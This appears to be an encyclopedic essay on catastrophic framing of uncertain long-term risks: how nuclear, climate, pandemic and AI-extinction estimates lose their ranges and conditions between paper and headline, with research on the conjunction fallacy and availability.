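# Catastrophic framing of uncertain long-term risks: effects on public opinion, policy and the statement of uncertainty

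## What catastrophic framing is

Catastrophic framing means presenting an uncertain risk mainly through its worst possible outcome, often with a vivid scenario and a call for urgent action. Campaigners, scientists, officials and journalists have used it for nuclear war, climate change, pandemics and, more recently, artificial intelligence. It is controversial because the evidence behind such a message nearly always supports a less alarming one as well.

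A survey on nuclear war gives a convenient example. Williams, Karger and colleagues (2024), in *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*, asked 110 specialists in nuclear weapons policy how likely it was that, by 2045, nuclear weapons would kill more than 10 million people within a five-year period. The median answer, with half the group above it and half below, was 5%. The middle half of the answers ran from 1% to 18.5%. A writer could pass this finding on in at least four ways:

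| Version | Message |
| --- | --- |
| Probability with a range | "Experts put the chance of a nuclear catastrophe by 2045 at about 5%, and half of them gave figures between 1% and 18.5%." |
| Central estimate | "Experts put the chance of a nuclear catastrophe by 2045 at 5%." |
| Worst case | "Nuclear war could kill more than 10 million people." |
| Story with a deadline | "A radar error on a winter night. A president with minutes to decide. Before 2045, 10 million people could be dead, unless governments act now." |

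All four are compatible with the survey. The winter night is fiction, but the survey covered this route to war, in which a state wrongly concludes that it is under attack and launches what it believes is a counterattack. The median expert gave a 1.3% chance of a detonation of this kind, of any size, by 2030.

The rows differ in framing. The communication scholar Robert Entman wrote in 1993 that people frame a subject when they select parts of it and make them stand out in what they write. Willamette University's *Selection and Salience (Entman)* reproduces this definition. In Entman's account, the selection promotes a definition of the problem, an explanation of its cause, a moral judgement or a remedy. The three-sentence story includes most of these. The bare 5% promotes very little, but it is also selective. It leaves out the spread of the answers and the results for two other groups in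 the same study. The median was 1% among 41 "superforecasters", people with an unusually good record in forecasting tournaments, and 10% among 401 members of the public.

A central estimate is the middle of the range of outcomes or probabilities that the evidence supports, and researchers must choose how to calculate it. Williams and colleagues used the median, partly because a few extreme answers have little effect on it. A quarter of the experts gave 18.5% or more, so the mean of their answers must be at least 6%.

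Ten million deaths, however, is a tail outcome, meaning one at the unlikely, extreme end of the range. Some participants doubted that a nuclear conflict would kill that many people without a large exchange aimed at major cities. So the 5% is a central estimate of the probability of a tail outcome, and the median expert's estimate implies a 95% chance that nothing on this scale happens before 2045. The worst-case message describes the tail outcome but leaves out its probability.

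The story is also a fear appeal, a message that describes a threat to persuade people to do what it recommends. The worst-case message would become a fear appeal if it included a demand. Plenty of catastrophic framing describes the disaster without recommending anything.

The message with the range comes closest to a calibrated statement, which is a claim worded with the confidence its evidence supports. (Forecasters are calibrated if the events they rate at 10% happen about one time in ten.) The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research, has made the most elaborate attempt to write this way. Its authors use one scale for confidence in a finding, based on the type, amount, quality and consistency of the evidence, and another for likelihood, expressed as a probability. In its 2013 summary, "likely" means a probability of 66–100% (van der Bles,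 van der Linden and colleagues, 2019, *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*). Without set definitions, readers can interpret the same phrase very differently. Williams and colleagues cite a 2018 survey in which readers took "a real possibility" to mean anything from 20% to 80%.

### The risk and the frame

Catastrophic framing is a way of describing a risk. Whether a chain of events could kill millions of people does not depend on how anyone describes it. A city may face a grave earthquake risk that its engineers describe only in tables, and a newspaper may describe a tiny risk in catastrophic terms.

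Researchers set the threshold for "catastrophic" in very different places. Williams and colleagues set it at 10 million deaths. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), which surveyed 272 AI experts over three rounds, sets it at more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or intangible harm on the scale of a civilisation. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) defines a catastrophe as the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years. It classes $100 billion in damage, or an accident that kills 50 people, as only a "major harm event". A cyberattack that caused more than $100 billion in losses but killed no one would therefore be a catastrophe in the second study but not in the third. The institute's median expert gave a 62% chance of a major harm event from AI by 2050, but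 the median for a catastrophe from AI by 2100 was 2% if AI progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid. Citing the 62% as the chance of an AI catastrophe would confuse the institute's two categories.

A frame can be accurate, exaggerated or understated. "Nuclear war could kill more than 10 million people" is accurate, though it doesn't give the odds. The same is true of *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*, a headline in the Australian trade publication IDM about Saeri and colleagues' study of 272 experts. The experts gave 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk a more than 10% probability of a catastrophic outcome within five years if nobody adds new safeguards. The headline includes the date, but a reader who takes "catastrophic" to mean mass death will not guess that a financial loss could also qualify. Saeri and colleagues say in a footnote that their figures reflect expert beliefs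 and are not calibrated real-world frequencies.

People often exaggerate by leaving out uncertainty. Van der Bles and colleagues give the example of the dossier on Iraq's weapons of mass destruction that the British government published in September 2002. After the 2003 invasion, the Iraq Survey Group found no active weapons. An official inquiry, the Butler Review, concluded that nobody had deliberately distorted the report, but that the public version had left out or toned down the uncertainty expressed in the secret assessments.

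A single vague phrase can understate a risk. Williams and colleagues recount that before the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff put the probability of success at 30% but told President Kennedy that the plan had "a fair chance". Kennedy reportedly took this to mean that the odds were favourable. A calibrated statement would have included the 70% chance of failure.

Framing can also enter earlier, in the questions researchers ask. In January 2024 headlines announced that AI researchers saw a 5% chance of human extinction from AI. The headlines were based on an AI Impacts survey of 2,778 researchers, half of whom put the probability of extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity at 5% or more. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, had declined to take part. In Scientific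 American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he objected that some questions told respondents to assume that machines able to outperform people at every task would eventually exist. Katja Grace, who co-led the survey, replied that it matters whether most researchers in the field consider existential risk a concern, and that at least one survey should find out.

Both have a point. Respondents were free to answer zero, so the questions did not force an alarming result. But when a question has a built-in assumption, the answer is a forecast conditional on that assumption, and a headline that drops the assumption overstates what respondents said. A headline that reported the Forecasting Research Institute's 10% without "if progress is rapid" would do the same.

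### Why long-term risks are different

Wording matters for every risk, but people can eventually check warnings about house fires or flu seasons. Insurers count fires, and by next winter people will know whether this winter's flu warning was accurate. For long-term catastrophic risks, there is much less to check a warning against.

Past frequencies offer little help in estimating the probability of nuclear war or human extinction. Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, and human extinction has never happened. Climate scientists and epidemiologists can use computational models, but Williams and colleagues argue that such models do not easily capture the political and human factors behind a nuclear war. They propose collecting considered judgements instead, but most of the evidence that skilled forecasters beat chance covers horizons of one to six months.

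Feedback is also very slow. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023), in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, used forecasts from 1988 and 1997 about borders and the spread of nuclear weapons. They could not score all of these until 2022, and they cannot score the forecasts of nuclear war over a century until 2097. Shorter-term forecasts may also be hard to judge from the outcome. In 2005, a survey of 79 security specialists gave a median 20% chance of a nuclear attack within ten years. No attack occurred, but the median forecast had given that outcome an 80% chance.

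So far, people's accuracy on short-run questions does not show whose estimates of long-term risk to trust. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* analyzes the institute's 2022 tournament, which put 172 questions about threats to humanity to 169 experts and superforecasters. It compares each person's accuracy on the 38 questions that had resolved with that person's beliefs about long-term risk, and finds correlations close to zero.

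Experts also dispute the underlying models. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) describes one camp that sees AI as a tool people can control and puts the risk low, and another that sees it as a potentially uncontrollable agent and puts the risk high. The term "p(doom)" is slang for the probability of an AI catastrophe. More data of the ordinary kind will not necessarily bring the camps together, because they disagree about what the data describe.

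Finally, much of the harm may fall on people not yet born, who cannot answer surveys, vote or object to a badly worded warning. This matters most for existential risks, which are risks of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future, because nearly everyone who would lose something does not exist yet. How much weight to give their interests is a moral question that forecasting cannot settle.

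The probability of a long-term risk also depends on the period it covers. If an event has the same probability f each year, and the years are independent, its probability over T years is 1 − (1 − f)^T. Tetlock and colleagues give the example of a 1% annual chance of nuclear war, which compounds to 63.4% over a century. People who add the annual probabilities get 100%, and people who average them get 1%. On the same assumptions, the nuclear experts' estimate of 5% by 2045 is equivalent to about 0.25% a year, or about 22% over a hundred years. A writer can make the same estimate sound alarming by quoting the figure for a century, or reassuring by quoting the figure for a year, without saying anything false.

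### Known odds, unknown odds and disagreement

The word "uncertain" covers several conditions that call for different wording. Van der Bles and colleagues give the example of a coin that somebody has tossed and covered. The odds are known, so a person can say with confidence that the chance of heads is one half without knowing which side is up. If the coin came from a trickster and may have two heads, the odds themselves are uncertain. That uncertainty depends on how much one knows about the trickster, which is hard to quantify. The economists Frank Knight and John Maynard Keynes drew a similar distinction between risks that people can quantify and a deeper uncertainty that they cannot.

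Experts may also disagree about how likely something is. Before the 2011 raid on Osama bin Laden's compound, some intelligence officers put the chance that he was there at 30 or 40%, and others at 80 or 90%. President Obama summed up the discussion as "basically 50–50". That may have been a sensible guide to action, but it described the evidence poorly because it made two confident, conflicting judgements sound like one undecided one.

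The range in the nuclear survey is an example. Each expert gave a single figure, so the spread from 1% to 18.5% measures how far the experts differ and gives little information about how unsure each one was. The Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025) treats measured disagreement between forecasters and specialists as some indication of the uncertainty in a forecast. That is reasonable up to a point, but agreement can also mislead. In the 2022 tournament, domain experts put the chance of AI reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 at 8.6%, and superforecasters put it at 2.3%. AI reached that level in July 2025, though both groups had thought it unlikely.

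Estimates of the risk from AI differ so widely that a central estimate may match nobody's view. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* covers 22 people chosen because they disagreed. The concerned group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptical group put it at 0.12%, a gap of more than 160 times. Quoting only one of these figures, whether to warn about the risk or to dismiss it, is a mistake. A calibrated statement would include both figures and who holds them. When the odds are in doubt, it would also include a comment on the quality of the evidence, since a number alone tends to sound firmer than it is.

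### Three questions about the frame

Arguments about alarmism tend to mix three questions that need different kinds of evidence: whether a catastrophic frame distorts the science, whether it moves people and governments, and whether it is right to use one. Judging distortion requires comparing the message with the research behind it. Judging whether a frame moves anyone requires experiments and historical evidence. The ethical question depends on what communicators owe their audience, and on what they may do when they believe that lives depend on being heard.

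The answers can easily differ. The worst-case sentence about nuclear war distorts nothing, but it might leave readers unmoved or persuade them that nothing can be done. The Iraq dossier misstated how certain the intelligence was, and van der Bles and colleagues write that, in Britain at least, observers considered the missing uncertainties key to paving the way to war. A message's success also doesn't settle whether it was right. Someone who judges messages by their results might forgive an exaggeration that led to a good policy, while someone who thinks citizens have a right to the evidence would not. The climate scientist Stephen Schneider described this conflict as a dilemma for scientists who speak in public.

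Reassuring statements should be judged by the same questions. "Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945" is as accurate as "nuclear war could kill more than 10 million people", and both omit the 5% probability. Voters and governments will have to make decisions long before 2045, when people can see which statement was the better guide.

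## How a range of outcomes becomes one catastrophe story

Expert estimates usually reach the public in stages. Researchers write a paper and then an abstract, a press officer writes a release, a journalist writes a story and an editor writes the headline. Campaigners and politicians may then repeat whichever sentence suits them. Each writer has less space than the one before and a different reason for writing.

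In a fictional example, five specialists estimate the chance that an engineered pandemic will kill more than 100 million people in the next 100 years, assuming governments add no new safeguards. They answer 0.1%, 0.5%, 2%, 5% and 20%, so the median is 2%. The specialist who answered 0.1% also objects that such a pathogen would be far harder to build than the question implies.

| Stage | Wording | What drops out |
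| --- | --- | --- |
| Paper | "The median estimate was 2% over a century, assuming no new safeguards. Answers ran from 0.1% to 20%, and one respondent thought the scenario technically far-fetched." | Nothing |
| Abstract | "Experts put the risk at 2% over a century if governments add no safeguards (range 0.1–20%)." | The dissent |
| Press release | "The risk of a catastrophic pandemic over the next century could be as high as 20%, experts warn." | The median, the low end, the condition |
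| Headline | "One-in-five risk of pandemic that kills 100 million" | The time span, "as high as" |
| Campaign | "Scientists have warned us. Act now, or 100 million people will die." | The probability |

The press release is still literally accurate, because one specialist did answer 20%, but it uses that answer to represent all five. The headline is wrong and doesn't state the period. The median estimate is about 0.02% a year, but a reader who thinks the headline covers the next ten years will infer about 2.2% a year, more than a hundred times as much.

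Someone who wants to reassure people can do the same with the low end of the range. The press release would put the risk "as low as one in a thousand", the headline would be "Experts play down pandemic fears", and a lobbyist could call new safeguards unnecessary, even though every answer assumed no new safeguards. The figure in the alarming release is ten times the median, and the figure in the reassuring one is one-twentieth of the median.

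Even the researchers must choose how to summarize the five answers. The mean is 5.5%, nearly three times the median, and they could honestly report either.

### Exaggeration in press releases

Much of the exaggeration in science news happens before a journalist sees the work, though scientists often blame journalists for it. *The association between exaggeration in health related science news* (Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues, 2014) compared 462 press releases on health-related research, issued by 20 leading British universities in 2011, with the journal articles behind them and the 668 resulting news stories.

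A press release or news story counted as exaggerated if it gave more direct advice, made a stronger causal claim from a correlation, or applied results from animals or cells to people more freely than the journal article did. On the team's seven-point scale for causal claims, "drinking wine is associated with increased cancer rates" ranks well below "drinking wine increases cancer risk".

| Type of claim | Exaggerated releases | Exaggerated news after an exaggerated release | Exaggerated news after a faithful release | Odds ratio |
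| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Advice | 40% | 58% | 17% | 6.5 |
| Cause from correlation | 33% | 81% | 18% | 20 |
| Animals or cells to humans | 36% | 86% | 10% | 56 |

For causal claims, the odds that news was exaggerated were about 4.3 to 1 after an exaggerated press release and about 0.2 to 1 after a faithful one, an odds ratio of roughly 20.

The study was observational, so it can't prove that the releases caused the exaggerated news stories. Some articles may be easy for both press officers and journalists to exaggerate. But because journalists rely heavily on releases and scientists normally approve them before they go out, Sumner and colleagues put most of the responsibility on the scientists. They also cite earlier research on clinical trials, in which only four of 41 news stories contained spin that wasn't in the article's abstract. Some of the exaggeration begins in the journal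 articles themselves.

The team found no clear sign that exaggeration wins press releases more coverage, which is presumably its purpose. Among releases on correlational research, 57% of the exaggerated ones and 50% of the others led to at least one news story, a gap well within the margin of error. Caveats did not seem to put journalists off either, though few releases included any. Universities may have noticed the study, since *Causal overstatements reduced in press releases following academic study of health news* (Bratton, Adams and colleagues, 2020) reports a decline in such overstatements after it.

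None of these studies measured how often headlines omit a probability range or time span given in the original paper, but they suggest that researchers who want accurate coverage of a catastrophic risk should start with their own press release.

### RCP8.5 and "business as usual"

A similar problem developed more slowly in the climate science literature. To project warming, climate scientists need assumptions about future emissions, which modellers supply as a standard set of scenarios. Each projection holds only if emissions follow the path its scenario assumes.

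RCP8.5 was the highest of four scenarios that researchers published around 2011. The 8.5 is the extra energy, in watts per square metre, that human activity adds to the Earth's energy balance by 2100. McSweeney, Keating and Hausfather (2026) explain in *Factcheck* that RCP8.5 represented roughly the 90th percentile of the "baseline" scenarios then available, which assume no climate policy, so about nine in ten of them had lower emissions. Under RCP8.5, the IPCC projected 4.3°C of warming by the last two decades of the century, with a likely range of 3.2°C to 5.4°C.

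Some researchers then described RCP8.5 as "business as usual". Modellers use a baseline to measure the effect of policy, but most readers take "business as usual" to mean what will happen if nothing much changes, so the phrase made a path near the top of the range look like the expected one. Skeptical Science's *On the death of RCP8.5* attributes this partly to poor communication between the energy modellers who build scenarios and the climate scientists who use them.

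The label was more plausible in 2011 than it is now. Global CO2 emissions had risen by 30% over the previous decade, and coal use by nearly 50%. Emissions growth then flattened, and over the past decade emissions have been closer to a medium scenario, RCP4.5. A 2017 analysis also found that RCP8.5 would require coal use to grow fivefold by 2100, which it called "exceptionally unlikely".

In *Emissions*, published in *Nature*, Hausfather and Peters (2020) urged scientists to stop presenting the worst case as the most likely outcome and argued that realistic baselines would lead to better policy. About a month earlier, Hausfather had estimated that business as usual would lead to about 3°C of warming.

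One reply, Mann's (2020) *The STORY about the 'business as usual' story is misleading*, pointed out that a Wall Street Journal op-ed dismissing the need for rapid emissions cuts had relied heavily on an earlier piece by Hausfather. That is a fair warning about how people use a correction, but it doesn't affect whether the correction is right. A milder reply on the climate scientists' blog RealClimate (2020) said that dropping the phrase would be fine, "just not very substantive".

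*RCP8.5 tracks cumulative CO2 emissions* (2020) gave the most direct defence of the scenario, reporting that it matched total historical emissions to within 1% and was the best fit up to mid-century under current and stated policies. This supports using RCP8.5 for near-term risks, but it is weaker support for the end of the century, when the scenario depends on heavy coal use. By 2022 the IPCC had concluded, as quoted in Climate Matters' *RCP-8.5*, that high-end scenarios are useful for exploring high-end risks but that scientists should not present them as business as usual.

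The scenario itself has since been retired. For the next generation of climate models, Van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues (2026), in *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)*, judged emissions as high as those in RCP8.5's successor "implausible", citing cheaper renewables, climate policy and recent emission trends. They call plausibility a subjective judgement and decline to give any scenario a probability. Hausfather (2026), in *The CMIP7 emissions scenarios*, sets out the results:

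| | Previous scenarios | New scenarios |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lowest warming in 2100 | 1.5°C | 1.6°C |
| Warming in 2100 on a path similar to current policies | – | 2.9°C |
| Highest warming in 2100 | 4.7°C | 3.3°C |

In May 2026 President Trump responded to this news with "GOOD RIDDANCE!" and wrote that the UN's top climate committee had admitted its projections were "WRONG! WRONG! WRONG!" McSweeney and colleagues point out that the IPCC doesn't create these scenarios and had admitted nothing of the kind. Trump also left out the findings that limiting warming to 1.5°C without a significant overshoot is no longer possible and that the world is heading for 2.5°C to 3°C, a level the UN has described as "catastrophic". By treating the end of RCP8.5 as the end of the problem, his post hid the more probable outcomes, just as presenting RCP8.5 as the expected future had.

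In September 2026 Hausfather and the journalist David Wallace-Wells wrote in the New York Times that a new round of climate "forecasts" was alarming. Pielke (2026), in *Fool Us Once*, objected that these are scenarios, not forecasts, and accused them of smuggling RCP8.5 back in. Pielke is right that they are not forecasts, since nobody has attached probabilities to the emissions paths. His accusation is less convincing, because the new high scenario has about half the cumulative CO2 emissions of its predecessors, and the chance of extreme warming under it comes from uncertainty about how strongly the climate will respond. According to the modellers' own explainer, IAMC's *Scenarios for CMIP7*, warming could still exceed 4°C by 2100.

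### The 5% chance of doom

The January 2024 headlines about a 5% chance of extinction from AI rested on one number from a long survey by AI Impacts, which asked about extinction in several ways. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) gives the wordings and the answers. Each respondent saw one of the first three questions, chosen at random, and nearly everyone also answered the last one.

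| What the question asked about | Respondents | Median | Mean |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Future AI advances causing "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| The same, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI causing the same outcome | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| An "extremely bad" long-run outcome, such as extinction, assuming that machines come to outperform people at every task | 2,704 | 5% | 9% |

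The median in the third row, for extinction through losing control of AI, is twice the median for extinction from AI by any route, even though one route cannot be more probable than all of them together. Different people answered the two questions, so no respondent contradicted themselves, but naming the mechanism seems to have raised the group's median by as much as the entire headline figure.

Other changes in wording also had large effects. Researchers put a 50% chance on machines outperforming people at every *task* by 2047 and being able to do every *occupation* by 2116, although the two milestones are nearly the same. Grace and colleagues also cite an experiment in which college graduates gave extinction estimates almost a million times lower after seeing the odds of other rare events, such as death by lightning. Grace doubts that this effect would hold among AI researchers, partly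 because those who have thought most about the issue give similar or somewhat higher numbers.

The headlines left out the range of answers and the word "disempowerment". On the first question, the middle half of the answers spanned 19 percentage points, and the mean was more than three times the median because a minority gave very high figures. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Grace concedes that nobody knows how much of the 5% refers to literal extinction, that there is some evidence the share is low, and that the shorthand "risk of extinction" can mislead.

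Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, describe the 5% median as a frequently cited fact that people now call "p(doom)". The name makes the middle of a wide range of guesses sound like a measurement of the risk.

Campaigners have chosen other numbers from the same data. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a treaty proposal, includes the finding that 38% of respondents put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 10% or more. The proposal rightly keeps the condition that machines first outperform humans at all tasks, and 38% is the lowest of the four such shares that Grace and colleagues report, which go up to 51%. But the same paragraph begins with a "broad consensus" that the threat is significant, which is hard to reconcile with how widely the answers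 varied.

Some critics think the survey attracted worried people, and only 15% of those invited responded. AI Impacts has a good answer to this. The invitation did not mention risk, about 95% of those who started reached the end, and respondents who had thought "little" or "very little" about the subject also gave a median of 5%. So the figure is probably a fair account of what AI researchers said in late 2023. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam who took part and regretted it, told Scientific American that the questions encouraged speculation about extinction without specifying a mechanism. The researchers' guesses may still be inaccurate, and Grace herself recommends treating them as rough estimates.

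Newer numbers have not replaced it. AI Impacts ran another survey in 2024 but had not released the results by October 2025, and researchers still use the 2023 answers as the benchmark:

- *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) put an adapted version of the first question to the audience of an event at Harvard. Before the event, the median answer was in the 40–60% band. These were people who had chosen to attend, and their question included an extra phrase about "unimpeded" AI development.
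- *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports the answers of 241 AI models to the question. The models learned from text that includes the human debate, so their answers are not independent evidence of the risk.
- The Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 medians for an AI catastrophe are for mass death, not for extinction or disempowerment, so they are not an update of the 5%.

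The institute has also had to correct one of its own figures. In *Introducing LEAP*, its expert panel appeared to give a 23% chance of rapid AI progress by 2030. The question had asked what share of the panel would later say that such progress had happened, and the institute rewrote the sentence after readers pointed this out.

Individual estimates lose their conditions just as easily. A note in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) lists three. Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment, gave more than 10% within a decade. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, gave about 50% with no stated period. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly gave 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. A headline saying that insiders put the risk at "10% to 70%" would combine answers to three different questions. Across the whole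 field, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) contrasts computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, at 99%, with Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI, at effectively zero.

The best-known warning about AI avoids all of these problems by leaving out numbers. In May 2023 hundreds of scientists and executives signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety calling for the risk of extinction from AI to be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. It gives no probability, date or mechanism. Someone who thinks the risk is 1% and someone who thinks it is 50% could both sign it, so the signatures are evidence that many experts take the risk seriously but not of how large they think it is. The treaty proposal cites the statement as part of its case for a consensus. Readers have to infer the size of the risk from the comparison with nuclear war, and they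 may well guess higher or lower than the signatories would.

### Erring on the side of least drama

Scientists can also distort a risk by playing it down. Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues (2013) argued in *Climate Change Prediction: Erring on the Side of Least Drama?* that climate scientists tend to do this unintentionally. Scientists value restraint and detachment, so they ask for more evidence before accepting a dramatic result than before accepting a mild one. Outsiders who accuse them of alarmism add to the pressure to be cautious. As evidence, the paper cited changes such as sea-level rise and the loss of Arctic sea ice, which had matched or exceeded projections.

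In the IPCC's 2007 sea-level projection, for example, the tail outcome dropped out before any press officer or journalist was involved. The headline range was 18 to 59 centimetres by the 2090s, but it excluded future rapid changes in ice-sheet flow, which scientists did not yet understand well enough to estimate. Although the IPCC disclosed this exclusion, anyone who saw only the range would have taken 59 centimetres for the worst case.

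The least-drama thesis relies too heavily on selected cases. To establish a bias, one would need to examine a whole record of predictions, including those that ran too high. *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* (Hausfather, Drake and colleagues, 2020) did something close to this for global temperature. Of 17 projections published between 1970 and 2007, ten were consistent with what later happened, and 14 were once the team allowed for differences between assumed and actual emissions and other drivers of warming. The team found no systematic error in either direction. Undue caution is also hard to tell from ordinary ignorance, since a careful scientist may leave out a process because nobody can model it. And the same research community labelled RCP8.5 "business as usual", which erred towards more drama. The thesis looks stronger for ice and sea level than for climate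 science as a whole.

In *Climate Endgame*, Kemp, Xu and colleagues (2022) made a related complaint, that researchers had neglected the possibility that climate change could lead to worldwide societal collapse or even human extinction. They called the subject "dangerously underexplored" and proposed a research programme on extreme warming and on how famine, extreme weather, conflict and disease might compound one another. As a matter of risk management, they argued, a small chance of a very large loss deserves study, and research concentrated on 1.5°C and 2°C of warming cannot show how bad 4°C would be.

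Burgess, Pielke and Ritchie replied in a letter that catastrophic risks should be "neither understated nor overstated". They objected that studies of climate impacts already relied heavily on implausible scenarios such as RCP8.5, so extreme futures were, if anything, overrepresented. Kemp and colleagues answered that catastrophic risks are neglected, plausible and safe to study.

The two sides are partly counting different things. Hundreds of papers may use RCP8.5 to estimate crop yields or heat deaths without any of them asking whether a chain of failed harvests and wars could bring down governments. Burgess and colleagues have a good case about emissions, which the new scenarios have largely confirmed. The case Kemp and colleagues make about consequences is also good, and the retirement of RCP8.5 matters less for those consequences than it seems, because Hausfather reports a one-in-four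 chance that warming will exceed 4°C by 2150 under the new medium scenario, the one closest to current policies.

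## How vivid scenarios change judgements of likelihood

A chain of events like the one Kemp and colleagues want to study, from famine to conflict to the collapse of societies, makes a good story because each event explains the next. Adding an event tends to make the story more believable, but it also makes it less probable because one more thing has to happen.

### The conjunction rule

For any two events A and B, the probability that both happen is never greater than the probability that one of them does:

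P(A and B) ≤ P(A)

Adding a detail to a scenario cannot make it more probable, because the scenario could also happen without that detail. The fictional nuclear story that began with "a radar error on a winter night" is an example. If false alarms are equally likely at any hour of the year, and winter lasts three months and night twelve hours, only one false alarm in eight falls on a winter night. The story is therefore at most an eighth as probable as a war started by a false alarm at any time, although the detail makes the scene easier to picture.

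In *Extensional versus intuitive reasoning* (1983), the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman tested whether professionals respect the rule that two events together cannot be more probable than either one alone. In July 1982 they questioned 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them analysts from industry, universities and research institutes. Some participants estimated the probability of an outcome in 1983, and others estimated the probability of the same outcome together with a possible cause.

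| Event in 1983 | Average estimate (geometric mean) |
| --- | --- |
| The US and the Soviet Union suspend all diplomatic relations | 0.14% |
| Russia invades Poland, and the US and the Soviet Union suspend all diplomatic relations | 0.47% |
| US oil consumption falls by 30% | 0.22% |
| Oil prices rise dramatically, and US oil consumption falls by 30% | 0.36% |

Adding the invasion more than tripled the estimate, though it could not raise the true probability. Students at the University of British Columbia made the same error when judging the likelihood of a disaster. They gave a 2.2% chance to a North American flood that drowns more than 1,000 people, but a 3.1% chance to a Californian earthquake that causes such a flood.

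As in the AI Impacts survey, each person saw only one version, so nobody contradicted themselves. The two groups' answers are inconsistent, but that doesn't show which group was further from the truth. The question about Poland may have reminded forecasters of a danger that the others had overlooked, in which case 0.14% was too low. Tversky and Kahneman suspected instead that people naturally ask how likely a break in relations would be if Russia invaded, and that this much higher figure pulls up their estimate for the two events together. Both explanations could be partly right.

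Later researchers have mostly tested the rule with character sketches. The best known describes Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who once joined anti-nuclear demonstrations. In *Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias*, Chandrashekar, Cheng and colleagues (2021) recruited 1,032 people and asked separate groups how many of 100 people like Linda fit a given description. The average answer was 10 for "bank tellers" and 19 for "bank tellers and feminists", a difference of about half a standard deviation (d ≈ 0.5). A second sketch, of James, a dropout from a bohemian family, produced no such effect, with answers of 18 for "Republicans" and 15 for "Republicans and artists".

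*On the Conjunction Fallacy in Probability Judgment* (2010) reports that fewer people make the error when they earn a little money for correct answers, and far fewer when they can discuss the question in groups of three. Across the literature, payment helps only a little (d = 0.19). Wording also affects the error rate. Tversky and Kahneman asked students what percentage of men had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one. The second figure cannot be higher than the first, yet 65% of the students made it higher. When the question was about 100 individual men, only 25% did. However, these students could compare the two descriptions, while someone reading a scenario in a newspaper normally sees only one.

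### Long chains and many routes

A catastrophe scenario usually has more than two events. Suppose that a story has seven steps, and that each has an 80% chance of happening once the earlier ones have happened. A reader will find every step likely, but the probability of the whole story is

0.8⁷ ≈ 0.21

or about 21%. The story is nearly four times as likely to break down somewhere as to reach its end. The result is also sensitive to the figure for each step. At 90% a step the whole story has a 48% chance, and at 70% it has only 8%.

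Now suppose that ten different routes lead to the same disaster, and that each has a 5% chance, independently of the others. The chance that none of them happens is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, so the chance that at least one does is

1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40

or about 40%. Here a reader could look at any of the ten stories, rightly call it far-fetched, and still put the risk of the disaster eight times too low. Even proof that one of the stories is impossible would only reduce the total to 37%. Independence matters a great deal in this sum. If the routes always happened together the total would be 5%, and if no two could ever happen together it would be 50%.

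People can overrate one vivid scenario while underrating the whole class of outcomes to which it belongs. Tversky and Kahneman thought that using scenarios to judge probability encourages both errors. The method favours an outcome that results from a series of likely steps, such as the success of a plan, over an equally probable outcome that can happen in many unlikely ways, such as the plan's failure. Nuclear deterrence is such a plan. It could fail through a faulty radar, a misread military exercise or a disobedient officer, and none of these is a very convincing forecast by itself.

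Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the best-known people warning about AI, applied the conjunction rule to futurists in his essay *Conjunction Fallacy*, where he invited readers to count the details in their favourite futurist's predictions. This is a good test of a single story, but sceptics as well as campaigners can misapply the rule. Someone who splits a catastrophe into seven steps and multiplies their probabilities has estimated the probability of one sequence. The result is the probability of the catastrophe only if every step is necessary. It will also be too low if the sceptic estimates each step in isolation, because later steps often become more probable once earlier ones have happened. For example, a government that has already lost control of its cities is more likely to lose control of its army.

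### Memory and imagination

In 1973 Tversky and Kahneman proposed that people often judge how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind, a shortcut they called the availability heuristic. Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues (1978), in *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events*, looked for its effects in people's estimates of how many Americans die each year from each of 41 causes. People overestimated rare causes and underestimated common ones. They also overestimated some causes relative to others that were equally common, and the pattern supported the team's prediction that dramatic deaths, such as homicides and disasters, would seem more common than deaths from "quiet killers".

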